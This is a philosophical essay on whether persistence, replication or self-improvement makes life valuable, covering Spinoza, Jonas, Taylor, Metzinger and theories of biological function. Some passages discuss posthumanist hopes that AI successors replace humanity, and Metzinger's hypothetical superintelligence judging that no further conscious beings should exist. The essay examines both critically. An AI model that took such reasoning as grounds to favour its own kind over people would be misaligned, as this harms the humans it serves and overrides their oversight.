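# Whether persistence, replication or self-improvement grounds the value of life

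## What it means to ground the value of life in a property

Some philosophers and scientists ground the value of life in a property of living things. They think a living thing matters because it keeps itself in existence, makes more of its kind, or gets better at what it does, whether individually or over its line of descent. Others think none of this matters unless someone is there to feel it. This dispute in ethics and the philosophy of biology also matters in practice, because machines might persist, copy themselves and improve too, and a few writers look forward to such machines replacing humanity.

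An *Escherichia coli* cell in warm broth repairs breaks in its DNA, replaces worn proteins and pumps ions across its membrane. If it stopped doing these things, it would soon fall apart. In good conditions it divides about every twenty minutes. When the glucose runs out, it can switch on the genes for digesting lactose, and over thousands of generations its descendants may come to do things that it never could. Which of these facts, if any, makes it good that the bacterium exists? "None of them" is a respectable answer, and most people seem to act on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life*, many people talk as though being alive gives something moral standing, yet most don't mind killing bacteria to keep things clean.

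### Persisting, copying and improving

*Self-persistence* is a system's activity of keeping itself in existence. A granite boulder will outlast every bacterium now alive, but it does nothing to bring that about, so it is not self-persistent. This property belongs most naturally to the individual organism, since the individual cell does the repairing. People also speak of a lineage or a species persisting, but it is much less clear whether a lineage does anything to keep itself going beyond what its members do.

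*Self-replication* is a system's production of further systems of its own kind. An individual replicates, and the result appears in its lineage. Replication and persistence do not always occur together. When *E. coli* divides, no parent remains beside its offspring. One can say that the old cell has ended or that it continues as both halves, but on neither description has one cell simply kept itself going. A mule maintains itself as well as a horse does but almost never has a foal.

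*Self-improvement* is a change that a system or lineage makes in itself and that makes it better by some stated standard. When a cell switches to lactose, it changes itself, and the change is an improvement by the standard of obtaining food. Antibiotic resistance usually works differently. A mutation arises by chance in one cell, the drug kills the others, and the population ends up hardier. The population has improved, but it can only loosely be said to have made the improvement in itself. Resistance is also not an improvement by every standard, since resistant strains often grow more slowly than their rivals once the drug is gone.

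Evolutionary theory cannot supply a standard for what counts as better. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of the fittest to survive. If the Earth gradually cooled, he argued, the survivors might be a species that we would think infinitely lower than ourselves. Anyone who says that life is valuable because it improves therefore has to say what counts as improvement. They also have to say whether they mean the value of individuals or of populations. Evolution happens to populations, so if evolving is what matters, a single bacterium would seem to matter only as a member of a population.

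### Defining life and valuing it

Someone who says that life just *is* self-maintenance, or just *is* replication, may be answering any of three questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others.

One question is what defines life. Researchers have proposed perhaps thousands of definitions and have not agreed on one. NASA's working definition is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on life, this might include viruses but exclude mules. Some definitions apply to single organisms and others to collectives, up to entire planets.

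Another question is what is good for a living thing. Sugar is good for *E. coli* and bleach is bad for it. We can know this without a definition of life, even about a microbe we are trying to kill.

The remaining question is what makes the thing's existence good, and no amount of information about sugar and bleach answers it by itself.

In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), under a heading about what is good and what is evil, the philosopher Clément Vidal names fitness as the "implicit value governing all life", by which he means survival, growth, development and reproduction. This is at least arguable as a description of what organisms tend towards. Within a few lines, however, he also treats fitness as a foundation for human well-being, and then for how a person should act. Vidal may be able to defend each of these steps, but they are separate, and the biology helps only with the description.

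If a property grounds the value of life, anything with that property has the value, whether or not a biologist would call it living, and a living thing without the property lacks the value. This is why machines can be considered at all. It also makes mules an awkward case for any theory that ties value to having offspring, since they are almost always sterile.

### Kinds of value

Some strains of *E. coli* make insulin for people with diabetes. This gives them *instrumental* value, meaning they are good because of something else they help bring about. Such explanations have to stop somewhere. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), helping others is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it brings them pleasure. If someone then asks what is good about pleasure, the only reply may be that it just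 is. Whatever comes at the end of such a chain has *intrinsic* value, or value for its own sake.

A property *grounds* a thing's value when the thing is valuable because it has that property. Intrinsic value can be grounded in this way too, since a pleasant experience may be good for its own sake and still be good because it is pleasant. Similarly, someone who grounds a bacterium's value in self-repair need not think that the bacterium is useful for anything. The claim that self-repair makes a thing valuable can be mistaken for the claim that self-repair is itself valuable wherever it occurs. A person can accept the first claim without the second, and the second seems to give a much stronger reason to create more self-repair.

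Moore proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining a thing existing in absolute isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. For example, we could ask whether a universe that only ever contained one bacterium and its broth would be better than an empty one. People will answer differently, and the test gives no way of telling who is right, but it does exclude the bacterium's effects on others, such as producing insulin or causing food poisoning. Moore came to hold the stricter view that the intrinsic value of a state of affairs depends only on its intrinsic properties, the ones it has apart from its relations to anything else. Others, such as A. C. Ewing, allowed some relations to count, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) records. Having offspring is a relation, so on the strict view actual offspring could add nothing to the intrinsic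 value of the parent's own existence, although the larger state of affairs that includes them both might have value of its own.

A thing has a *good of its own* if events can be good or bad for it, apart from its use to others. This is different from having intrinsic value. The entry on intrinsic value in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with John, a villain. Being healthy is good for John, but one may still deny that his health is good, or even insist that it is bad. Similarly, a flea's gut is a good environment for the plague bacillus, but we need not conclude that the world is better when the bacillus thrives.

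A thing has *moral considerability* if its good gives moral agents reasons to act. Kenneth Goodpaster's 1978 paper *On Being Morally Considerable* did much to popularize the term, and argued that being alive is enough to have this standing. Goodpaster separated considerability from moral *significance*, the weight that a thing's good carries against the good of others. This distinction makes his view less extreme than it first sounds, because a bacterium could be considerable even if people's interest in a clean kitchen always outweighed its good.

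The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes two main ways philosophers understand the requirement. For utilitarians, the interests of a morally considerable being must be counted when calculating which action produces the greatest utility. For non-utilitarians, there are reasons to act for the being's own sake, which come before any such calculation and may conflict with its result. Philosophers separately disagree about which beings qualify. Biocentrism counts every living organism, a view that DRZE's *Biocentrism*, a short guide from a German bioethics centre, associates with Paul Taylor and Hans Jonas. Sentientism counts only beings capable of conscious experience. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* reports that many philosophers think consciousness is necessary for moral standing, though a growing number disagree.

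### From "is" to "ought"

A bacterium repairs its DNA, but it does not follow from this fact alone that one ought not to destroy it. That conclusion needs the further premise that one ought not to destroy things that repair themselves, which is exactly what a sceptic will dispute. David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that moral writers pass from "is" to "ought" without remark, and he found it "altogether inconceivable" how "ought" could be deduced from "is". Readers commonly take him to mean that no moral conclusion follows from wholly non-moral premises, a thesis that Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* calls "No-Ought-From-Is". Whether Hume meant quite this has long been disputed. On another reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* also describes, his point was that people could not have discovered virtue and vice by reasoning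 alone, without any feeling. The argument about the bacterium does not depend on which reading is right.

Moore's *open question argument* is directed instead at definitions of "good". If "good" simply meant "self-sustaining", asking whether a self-sustaining thing is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, and it plainly isn't. Moore claimed in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, another chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that the question stays open whatever the definition.

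The best-known objection is that this shows only that two *concepts* differ. "Water" and "H2O" are different concepts too, yet chemists discovered that water is H2O, and perhaps goodness could turn out to be a natural property in the same way. Defenders of Moore reply that "water" picks out whatever stuff explains the behaviour of lakes and rivers, which leaves a gap for chemistry to fill, while "good" leaves no such gap. Philosophers have reached no consensus. They also use Moore's phrase "the naturalistic fallacy" for several different things. PhilPapers' *the naturalistic fallacy* separates the definition of moral concepts in natural terms, the identification of moral properties with natural ones, and the derivation of an "ought" from an "is". Moore's favourite example of the fallacy was the Victorian evolutionist Herbert Spencer, but Weinstein, in his encyclopedia entry on Spencer, thinks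 that Moore was wrong to accuse him of it.

Self-repair or replication may still ground value, but anyone who holds this view needs an evaluative premise and has to argue for it explicitly.

### The five-step argument

The argument goes from a property of living things, F, to the desirability of artificial successors. F is self-persistence, self-replication or self-improvement. An artificial successor is a made being, or a population of them, that takes over the place humans now hold.

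1. Living things characteristically have property F.
2. F gives them a good of their own.
3. That good gives others moral reasons.
4. Those reasons favour more F or more bearers of F.
5. Artificial successors would have as much F or more, so their spread or takeover is desirable.

Step 1 is a biological claim, and the word "characteristically" allows for exceptions such as the mule, which is alive but usually sterile. The argument has to move from "is" to "ought" by step 3, and where it does so depends on what "a good of their own" means. If the phrase means only that, for example, sugar helps an organism and bleach harms it, step 2 is nearly biology as well, and the move happens at step 3. If the phrase already implies that the organism's flourishing deserves some regard, the move happens at step 2, and step 3 adds little. A writer who defends step 2 with the first meaning and step 3 with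 the second has no premise that supports the move.

Someone can accept the early steps without accepting the late ones. Taylor, for example, argues for the early ones. According to *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022), he holds that every organism has "conation", an innate inclination to continue to exist, expand and enhance itself. Conation combines something close to all three properties, and he uses it to defend respect for wild plants and animals. At the other end, some posthumanists look forward to artificial intelligence replacing humans. They may not have reached that view through these steps, but if they did, they had to accept a lot at step 5. That step includes a forecast of how much F the successors would have. It also moves from spread to takeover, although a world could get its additional F by *adding* artificial beings to the people already there, so favouring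 replacement requires some further reason for the people to go.

Someone who sincerely cares about living things can accept steps 1 to 3 and reject step 4. Suppose a forester accepts the first three steps about an old oak. The tree seals its wounds and draws up water, so drought is bad for it, and she thinks this gives her a reason not to hack at its bark for fun. It does not follow that she has a reason to plant oaks in the meadow, or that a valley with two thousand oaks is better than one with two hundred. Owe and colleagues note that a thing of intrinsic value may be something to increase for its own sake or something to respect for its own sake. The forester treats the oak as something to respect. Her reason concerns this oak and does not extend to acorns that never sprout.

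Steps 1 to 3 do not commit her to the consequentialist's claim that if one flourishing oak is good, two are better, other things being equal. That claim follows if she adds three premises: that the oak's flourishing makes the world better, that such value adds up from tree to tree, and that she ought to produce as much of it as she can.

Even someone who likes the idea of adding up value across bearers may object when the new bearers are copies. *Replication Ethics* (2017) considers the principle that identical lives have no independent value, which is motivated by the worry that an artificial intelligence could find the human life that is easiest to emulate and run it everywhere. Under that principle, a billion exact duplicates would contribute no more value than one. The principle can apply to software because software, unlike an oak, can be duplicated exactly.

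If a self-maintaining machine turned up in her valley, the forester could decide to treat it decently too without contradicting herself. She would still have no reason to clear the oaks or give up her house for it.

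## Self-persistence as the source of a good

An oak helps keep itself in existence when it seals a wound in its bark. Step 2 of the five-step argument is the claim that anything that helps keep itself in existence has a good of its own. Philosophers have defended this claim in several ways, and they introduce value at different points in their arguments.

### Spinoza's striving

In Part III of the *Ethics* (1677), the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza holds that everything, living or not, strives to stay in existence as far as its own power allows. He calls this striving *conatus*.

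Spinoza starts from the premise that only an external cause can destroy a thing. He reasons that a thing's definition states what it is, so nothing in the definition could abolish it. Each thing therefore resists whatever would destroy it. He adds that individual things express the power of God or Nature, and concludes in proposition 6 that each strives to go on existing. In proposition 7 he identifies this striving with the thing's actual essence, so an oak's striving to stay alive is not separate from its being an oak.

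Spinoza's premise that a thing contains nothing that tends to destroy it is doubtful. A lit candle burns itself out, and many plants die on schedule after setting seed. Spinoza could reply that external causes are at work in these cases too, but the more of a plant's own workings he counts as external, the weaker the premise becomes. Even if the premise is true, a thing might do nothing to preserve itself, as seems to be the case with a boulder. Only the claim about God's power supports the step from the premise to the conclusion that things strive to preserve themselves.

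Spinoza says that people judge something good because they strive for it, not the other way around. In Part IV of the Ethics, he defines the good as what we certainly know to be useful to us, and he explains usefulness in terms of preserving our being. This gives a clear version of step 2, but the good is always good *for* the one who strives, and it gives nobody else a reason to act. Spinoza accepts this consequence. He grants that animals have sensations but still holds that people may use them as they please, because their nature differs from ours.

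A recent reconstruction puts these ideas into the mathematics of dynamical systems. Yamaki and Churiki (2026), in *Conatus as Viability*, let P stand for a system's capacity to persist and write conatus as

E[dP/dt] ≥ 0

In words, the expected rate of change in that capacity is not negative. Yamaki and Churiki identify joy with a rise in P and sadness with a fall, and they count actions that raise viability as virtuous. They also say that the inequality must hold for anything to exist at all. This seems too strong, since an eighty-year-old exists even though her capacity to persist is probably declining. The ethical part is a separate stipulation. A tumour that gets better at evading the immune system raises its own P, but the inequality doesn't make that virtuous. Yamaki and Churiki also consider the total viability of a collective, which includes a term for how far its members help or hinder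 one another. That would count against the tumour, but somebody still has to decide who belongs to the collective.

### How a cell keeps itself going

Spinoza's striving is too broad to ground the value of *life* in particular, because it also applies to nonliving things. In 1972, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a narrower concept, *autopoiesis*, in which a system continuously produces its own parts and boundary.

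In *E. coli*, proteins in the membrane let sugar in. Enzymes inside the cell break the sugar down and use the energy and the fragments to replace worn-out molecules, including enzymes and the fatty molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their ingredients close enough together to react. Freethink's *Why death matters* gives the membrane as the classic example of autopoiesis, because the cell needs it to make the compounds that maintain it.

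Immanuel Kant described a similar circle in 1790 and noted that a watch lacks it. One wheel in a watch moves another but does not produce it, and the watch does not replace a part it loses. Wandschneider (2025), in *Life as Self-Maintenance*, contrasts the watch with the heart, liver and kidneys, which serve the organism that maintains them.

Varela called the condition of such a system *precarious*. The parts of a cell break down sooner or later, and only the cell working as a whole can replace them. If it stops working for long, its parts decay without being replaced. A granite boulder needs no supply of energy, because chemical bonds hold its minerals together. It would last longer in a cold, dry vault than on a hillside, whereas a growing cell cut off from food will starve.

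Bacterial spores are a difficult case for the view that an organism has a good because it actively maintains itself. A spore can survive for years with almost no metabolism, persisting much as a boulder does. One could reply that it remains ready to become active again, but then its good depends on a *capacity* for self-maintenance, and the activity itself matters less than it seemed to.

It is also unclear whether autopoiesis gives a cell any purposes. Kant thought that people have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, but that this shows nothing about the organisms themselves. One of his reasons was that causes precede their effects, so an effect could not be its own cause. Wandschneider replies that feedback removes this difficulty, because the output of a process can return as its input, and a system can steer towards a set value by ordinary causes. Science can therefore explain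 goal-directed behaviour, but thermostats show it too, and critics of biocentrism stress this similarity between organisms and artefacts.

Maturana and Varela's early work described living systems as purposeless. Varela accepted natural purposes only late in his life, drawing on Kant and Hans Jonas. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that autopoiesis, a system's continuing production of itself, is all or nothing, whereas things can go better or worse for an organism. He argued that the organism must also detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them. He called this *adaptivity*. Adding it gives a plausible sense in which warm broth suits *E. coli* better than cold broth, even though the cell survives in both.

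### Jonas and the good of having purposes

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that metabolism already gives an organism something at stake. An organism's matter is always changing while its form continues, so it does not depend on any particular atoms. Jonas regarded this as a kind of freedom, but one the organism cannot decline to exercise, because it dies when the exchange of matter stops. It therefore needs new matter and a world in which to find it. *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology* (Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, 2020) quotes his description of organisms as entities "whose being is their own doing" and is thus, in a sense, their task.

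"Need" can mean two things here. A cell needs sugar in the sense that it will fall apart without it, much as an engine needs oil. Jonas means something stronger, because he thinks that an organism has an inward side, a concern for its own continuation, even at the level of metabolism. The exchange of matter alone doesn't show that an organism has this concern. Some scientists connect self-maintenance with feeling, but that is a separate hypothesis with its own evidence.

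Jonas makes an explicit claim about value in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). What he calls an ontological axiom states that the capacity to have any purposes at all is good in itself and infinitely superior to having none. He presents this as an intuition and does not try to prove it. He then argues that humans are now responsible for the whole biosphere because their technology gives them power over it, and that their first duty is to ensure that humans continue to exist, since without them there would be no responsibility in the world.

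The French philosopher Paul Ricœur doubted in 1991 that biology could support this much. He thought it could show at most that life has an interest in its own continuation, while Jonas was asking for the survival of an authentically human life. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux reply that for Jonas an organism survives only by continually moving beyond its present condition, which makes evolution and eventually human beings possible. They leave aside whether the philosophy of biology is enough to ground ethics. Their reply corrects the view of Jonas as a philosopher of mere survival, but Ricœur's doubt remains, because moving beyond one's present condition is also just something that organisms do.

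### Taylor's outlook and Schweitzer's will to live

Paul Taylor does not rely on Jonas's axiom. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), he calls each organism a *teleological centre of life*, meaning that its growth, repair and behaviour work together to realize its own good, whether or not it is aware of anything. Someone who studies an oak closely can learn what benefits it and judge a drought from its standpoint without supposing that the oak thinks.

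Taylor says that an organism may have a good of its own and still lack *inherent worth*, the standing that would give others a reason to care about its good. To connect the two, he proposes a "biocentric outlook", which holds that humans belong to the community of life on the same terms as other species, that all these species depend on one another, that every organism is a teleological centre of life, and that humans are not inherently superior to the others. He argues that anyone rational and well informed who accepts this outlook will find respect the fitting attitude toward every organism, and that respecting organisms in this way means treating them as having inherent worth.

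Taylor's conclusion about value rests mostly on his denial of human superiority. Even if he is right that people have no good grounds for ranking themselves above oaks, it doesn't follow that oaks have inherent worth. A sentientist could agree that humans have no special rank and say that pain matters wherever it occurs, in humans or in mice, and that an oak in a drought feels none. Taylor would answer that the sentientist is singling out a capacity that some organisms have and others live perfectly well without. That is a fair challenge to the sentientist, but it doesn't show that oaks have inherent worth.

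The duties Taylor proposes are also modest. He asks people not to harm wild organisms or interfere with them, not to deceive or betray wild animals, and to make amends when they do wrong. None of these duties requires anyone to bring more organisms into existence.

The theologian and physician Albert Schweitzer had earlier argued more directly, from his own experience. Lindholm, Eftestøl and Sparby (2026), in *From Struggle for Existence to Autotelic Joy*, quote his starting point, "I am life which wills to live". He sees himself surrounded by other life that wills the same, and concludes that he owes it the reverence he has for his own. This appeal to consistency works well between two people but is much weaker between a person and a bacterium. Schweitzer knows his own will to live by feeling it, and a bacterium may have nothing like that feeling. If "will" means only that the bacterium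 does things that keep it alive, then what it shares with Schweitzer is not the felt will he began with.

Lindholm and colleagues argue that natural selection can't have produced striving, because it only sorts organisms that already strive to persist. They compare selection to rocks tumbling down a mountainside, where the heavy ones roll farther. The slope sorts the rocks by mass but does not give them mass. However, selection requires only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues got strands of viral RNA to evolve in test tubes supplied with a copying enzyme, even though the strands did nothing to maintain themselves. Metabolism may still have come before selection in the history of life, but that would not make metabolism good.

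### Measuring persistence

A formal measure at least helps clarify what self-persistence consists of. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define when information is meaningful to a physical system itself, and not just to a scientist studying it. Under their definition, information is meaningful if it is about the system's surroundings and the system needs it to continue existing.

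This requires a measure of how far a system exists, which they call *viability*. They use entropy, which is low when a system is almost certain to be in one of a few states and high when it could be in any of a great many. There are far more ways of being dead than alive. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* cell outnumber the living ones by a factor of around 2 to the power of 46 million. A system with high entropy is therefore very unlikely to be in one of the living arrangements. Viability is the negative of the entropy S:

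V = −S = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at the end of some chosen period. To find out what information contributes, one imagines scrambling it, so that the system's internal states no longer match its surroundings, and then lets events run as before. The *value of information* is the viability lost:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Suppose a cell lives in a drop of water with sugar on either the left or the right, with equal probability. The cell senses which side the sugar is on and swims there. A cell that goes the wrong way starves. To keep the numbers small, assume a living cell has 4 equally likely internal arrangements and a dead one has 1,024, and ignore the cell's position in the drop.

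With its sensing intact, the cell always feeds, and its entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With its sensing scrambled, it picks a side at random and is dead half the time. Its entropy is then 1 bit for the uncertainty about whether it is alive, plus half of the 2 bits for a live cell, plus half of the 10 bits for a dead one, for a total of 7 bits. Scrambling therefore reduces the cell's viability by 5 bits.

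A pebble has 4 equally likely arrangements while it remains whole. It remains whole wherever the sugar is, so scrambling changes nothing. A mutant cell senses sugar correctly but swims away from it, so it always starves. Scrambling helps the mutant because it then reaches the sugar half the time.

| System | Viability, information intact | Viability, information scrambled | Value of information |
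|---|---|---|---|
| Cell that seeks sugar | −2 bits | −7 bits | 5 bits |
| Pebble | −2 bits | −2 bits | 0 bits |
| Cell that flees sugar | −10 bits | −7 bits | −3 bits |

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model follows the same pattern. Their agent starts in the middle of five locations and knows which one has the food. Knowing this takes about 2.32 bits, but only about 1.37 of them are meaningful, because the agent can reach food in any of the three central locations immediately and gains nothing by telling them apart. Scrambling all of this information lowers the agent's viability by about 22.1 bits. The value of information is about −13.7 bits for a version of the agent that moves away from food.

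The pebble and the healthy cell in the table have the same viability. If viability measured how good it is that a thing exists, the pebble would do as well as the cell, and far better over a million years. They differ only in the last column, because the cell stays in order by responding to where the sugar is, while the pebble stays in order regardless. That column quantifies the earlier contrast between persisting and merely lasting, but it captures only the part of self-persistence that depends on information. A hurricane also scores low there, even though energy has to flow through it continually, because it would do about as well over any other patch of warm ocean.

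The "value" in "value of information" is instrumental, since it means usefulness for staying in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not claim to show that staying in existence is good. They acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, the boundary of the system and the time period. They also point out an odd feature of negative entropy, which is that a system can keep its entropy low without keeping its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They defend their approach by saying that a viability function can apply to any physical system, and that an agent with almost any goal has to stay in existence to achieve it. This makes persistence instrumentally valuable for almost any goal, but whatever value the goals have must come from elsewhere.

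Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves and turns towards food when its sensor detects some. They used the forager's expected lifetime as the measure of its viability and scrambled its information by adding error to the direction it set off in. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of error. Small errors made almost no difference, but past a critical level the expected lifetime fell sharply. They describe the forager as maintaining its "desired state of staying alive", but nothing in the model corresponds to a desire, and being alive means having more than zero fuel, a condition the researchers set. The forager also produces none of its own parts, so the measure can give a clear result for something that has no autopoiesis.

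### Sought, or good?

A cell that swims away from sugar as reliably as healthy cells swim towards it is a problem for the view that an organism's good is whatever it strives for. On that view, starvation is good for this cell. The natural reply is that sugar is good for the cell and its behaviour is defective, but this reply judges the cell's good by what helps it persist rather than by what it strives for.

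Persistence is also an imperfect standard. In some species of spider, the mother lets her young eat her, and a biologist who called this a malfunction would have misunderstood the species. Many theories of biological function explain what her behaviour is for in terms of reproduction. Friedrich Nietzsche went further and treated self-preservation as a side effect of what living things really seek.

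Even when an organism strives to persist, its striving doesn't show that its persistence is good. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Moore objected that "desirable" means what *ought* to be desired, so the fact that people desire something, such as cigarettes, doesn't show that it is desirable. Similarly, a cell's behavior can be evidence that the cell is organized to survive without being evidence that its survival is good.

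Jonas grants in reply that a particular purpose may be worthless or wicked, and that achieving it is good only relative to that purpose. But his axiom concerns the capacity to have purposes at all. A follower of the teaching of nirvana might reject the axiom, wanting to be free of all striving. Jonas says this person has made freedom from purposes into a purpose. He also thinks that no one can simply be indifferent, because whatever a person rejects becomes at least a negative value. He concludes that anyone who refuses the axiom must embrace a paradox.

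The argument partly works against a person who campaigns for the end of all purposes, but even here the paradox is mild. Someone can want to be rid of a craving, and want this only until the craving is gone, without thinking that wanting is good. The argument is weaker against a person who has plenty of purposes but sees no value in purposiveness as such. She thinks that her daughter's recovery is good and that torture is bad. She has no view about the purposes of bacteria and would not mind if there were fewer of them. Her position is not paradoxical, and it is probably the common one. Jonas needs to show that she is missing something, and so far he offers only the intuition. The intuition has some force, since a universe of striving creatures seems better to many people than a universe of gravel. But most people who picture such a universe also picture creatures that see and feel, so it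 is hard to know what they are responding to.

### The charge of existence bias

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks people should distrust such intuitions. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligent machine that shares human values and reasons about ethics better than humans do. The machine finds that conscious creatures on Earth suffer far more than they can notice, and it holds that no entity can suffer from its own non-existence. It concludes that it would be best if no more self-conscious beings came into existence on this planet. Metzinger argues that humans can't accept this conclusion, however good the arguments, because of what he calls *existence bias*. People will do almost anything to prolong their existence, he says, and they treat survival as the default goal when they are uncertain, even where this is irrational.

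Metzinger does not predict that any of this will happen. He says the premise about suffering may be false, and he denies that there are objective moral facts for the machine to discover.

Metzinger's charge of existence bias does not depend on the machine. Evolution would have given people a strong drive to exist whether or not their lives were good for them, because ancestors without the drive would have left fewer descendants. The drive is therefore poor evidence that existence is good. This is a serious problem for Schweitzer, who starts from his own experience of willing to live. It also weakens Jonas's axiom, since a creature with existence bias might well find it self-evident that striving is better than its absence. The charge has little force against Taylor, who never treats an oak's tendency to survive as evidence that its experiences are good on balance. He could accept everything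 Metzinger says about human psychology and still hold that drought is bad for oaks.

Horrobin (2008) starts from almost the same psychology as Metzinger but reaches the opposite conclusion. *On Being a Person Through Time*, his thesis on the ethics of extending human life, argues that persons are processes and that a drive to continue is part of what makes them persons. He infers that continued life has an inalienable value for them, whatever they judge. Both philosophers agree that the drive lies deeper than a person's considered opinions, but Metzinger treats this as a reason to discount it, while Horrobin makes it the "master value". The depth of the drive can't settle which of them is right. It may explain why people find it so hard to stop wanting to live, but a patient who refuses a ventilator after long thought is not mistaken merely because she still struggles for breath.

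One difficulty for Metzinger's argument is that evolution also gave animals their aversion to pain, and for the same kind of reason. If an evolutionary origin discredits the drive to exist, it seems to discredit the drive to escape suffering as well, and the machine's conclusion depends on taking suffering very seriously. Metzinger could answer that nobody infers that pain is bad from the fact that animals avoid it, because anyone in pain finds it bad directly. This is a good answer for creatures that feel pain, but it doesn't apply to a bacterium repairing its DNA, which as far as anyone knows feels nothing.

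## Machines, flames and species that pass the same tests

Drought is bad for an oak, even if the oak feels nothing. Rust seems bad for a can opener in much the same way, since a rusty can opener works badly. Yet almost nobody thinks people owe can openers anything. If the reasons for thinking an oak has a good of its own apply equally to a can opener, then either the can opener has one too, or those reasons don't show that the oak has one.

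Philosophers call this the *problem of scope*. Critics of biocentrism have raised it about machines since the 1970s, and more recently about flames, hurricanes, species and ecosystems. They target what Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, calls the Function Argument, which holds that all living organisms have a good of their own because they are goal-directed, functionally organized systems. For example, a tree's roots have the function of taking up water, so watering the tree is good for it. But a chef's knife also has parts with functions, such as a curved blade for rocking and a sharp edge for fine cuts. Cooks say that washing a knife by hand is good for it, and Moosavi thinks they usually mean only that it helps the knife work. A biocentrist has to explain why watering a tree is different, and the explanation depends on what it is for a part to have a function.

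### Two theories of function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that X has the function Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. Hearts fit this formula, but so do some things that have no function. In an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that holds the stick in place. The stick is there because of the backwash, and the backwash results from the stick's being there, but the stick isn't there in order to make a backwash.

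The *selected-effect theory* adds a history of selection to Wright's formula. A part's function is the effect for which selection preserved parts of that kind in the past. The heart's function is to pump because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, while the thumping sound made no difference. The theory handles malfunction well, because a failing heart still has the function for which its ancestors' hearts were selected. But Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that we would then learn nothing about how the animal works now from a part's function. Two physically identical hearts could have different functions because of their ancestry.

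Mossio and colleagues defend the *organisational theory*, on which a part's function is what it contributes to the upkeep of the system that upholds it. A heart sends nutrients to the body's cells, including its own, and if it stopped, the body would die and the heart with it. They set three conditions for a part to have a function:

1. The part helps to maintain the organization of the system.
2. That organization produces and maintains the part.
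3. The system is *differentiated*, meaning that it produces several distinct structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

The first two conditions describe a causal circle called *closure*. A candle flame has closure because its heat vaporizes wax, draws in oxygen and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, which produces the flame. But the chemicals in the flame all combine to produce a single pattern, so the flame has no separate parts with separate jobs and fails the third condition. A bacterium meets that condition because it has such parts, including its membrane and its DNA.

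### Nine cases

The table below applies both theories to nine cases. Some defenders of the selected-effect theory count only natural selection, while others also count a designer's choices, and several of the answers depend on which version is used.

| Case | Does it have functional parts on the selected-effect theory? | Does it have functional parts on the organisational theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes |
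| Mule | Yes, through its horse and donkey ancestors | Yes |
| Candle flame | No, unless the candle-maker's design counts | No, it has closure but no differentiation |
| Hurricane | No | No, for the same reason as the flame |
| Thermostat | Only if design counts | No, it regulates the room and doesn't maintain itself |
| Can opener | Only if design counts | No |
| Computer virus | Yes if design counts | No for a single copy, arguable for all the copies together |
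| Ant colony | Yes if selection acted on whole colonies | Probably yes |
| Synthetic cell | Yes if design counts | Yes |

Both theories imply that a mule's parts have functions, but they differ on what is good for the mule. Selection favoured horses and donkeys that bred, so on the selected-effect theory a mule's reproductive organs are for breeding, and its sterility is a lifelong malfunction. On the organisational theory, sterility does it no harm, because breeding would not help to maintain the mule. By the same reasoning, a fertile horse's sperm would seem to have no function, so organisational theorists have extended closure across generations.

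This extension also makes the computer virus a hard case. A single copy is a string of bits on a disk. It doesn't decay and rebuild itself, and the host computer carries out all its operations. But if the system is the whole population of copies, the routines for copying and for evading detection by antivirus software both help the population persist, and the population produces new instances of both. A theorist who counts a lineage of horses as one self-maintaining system needs a reason not to count the virus population.

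An ant colony fits the organisational theory well because it raises its own foragers, nurses and queens, which contribute to its upkeep in different ways. On the selected-effect theory, the answer depends on whether selection has acted on colonies as units, which biologists dispute. According to Dunnington's review of *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, the philosopher John Basl holds that selection acts on some groups of organisms, but rarely on species and never on ecosystems. If he is right, the theory implies that some colonies have a good of their own but most species and all ecosystems do not. This is awkward for environmentalists who care more about the survival of the tiger than about any one ant colony.

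The hurricane may not be as clear a case as the table suggests. A mature hurricane has an eye, an eyewall and spiral rainbands, so it is arguably slightly differentiated. Mossio and colleagues treat hurricanes as having a single pattern, but differentiation seems to come in degrees, so the theory needs a cut-off.

### Designed and accidental organisms

Synthetic organisms help separate the two theories because they can be alive without having evolved. People often think that artefacts have only instrumental value and that living things have more, sometimes because they are natural. Sandler (2012) points out in *Is artefactualness a value-relevant property of living things?* that the prospect of living artefacts means we must decide whether being an artefact affects a living thing's value.

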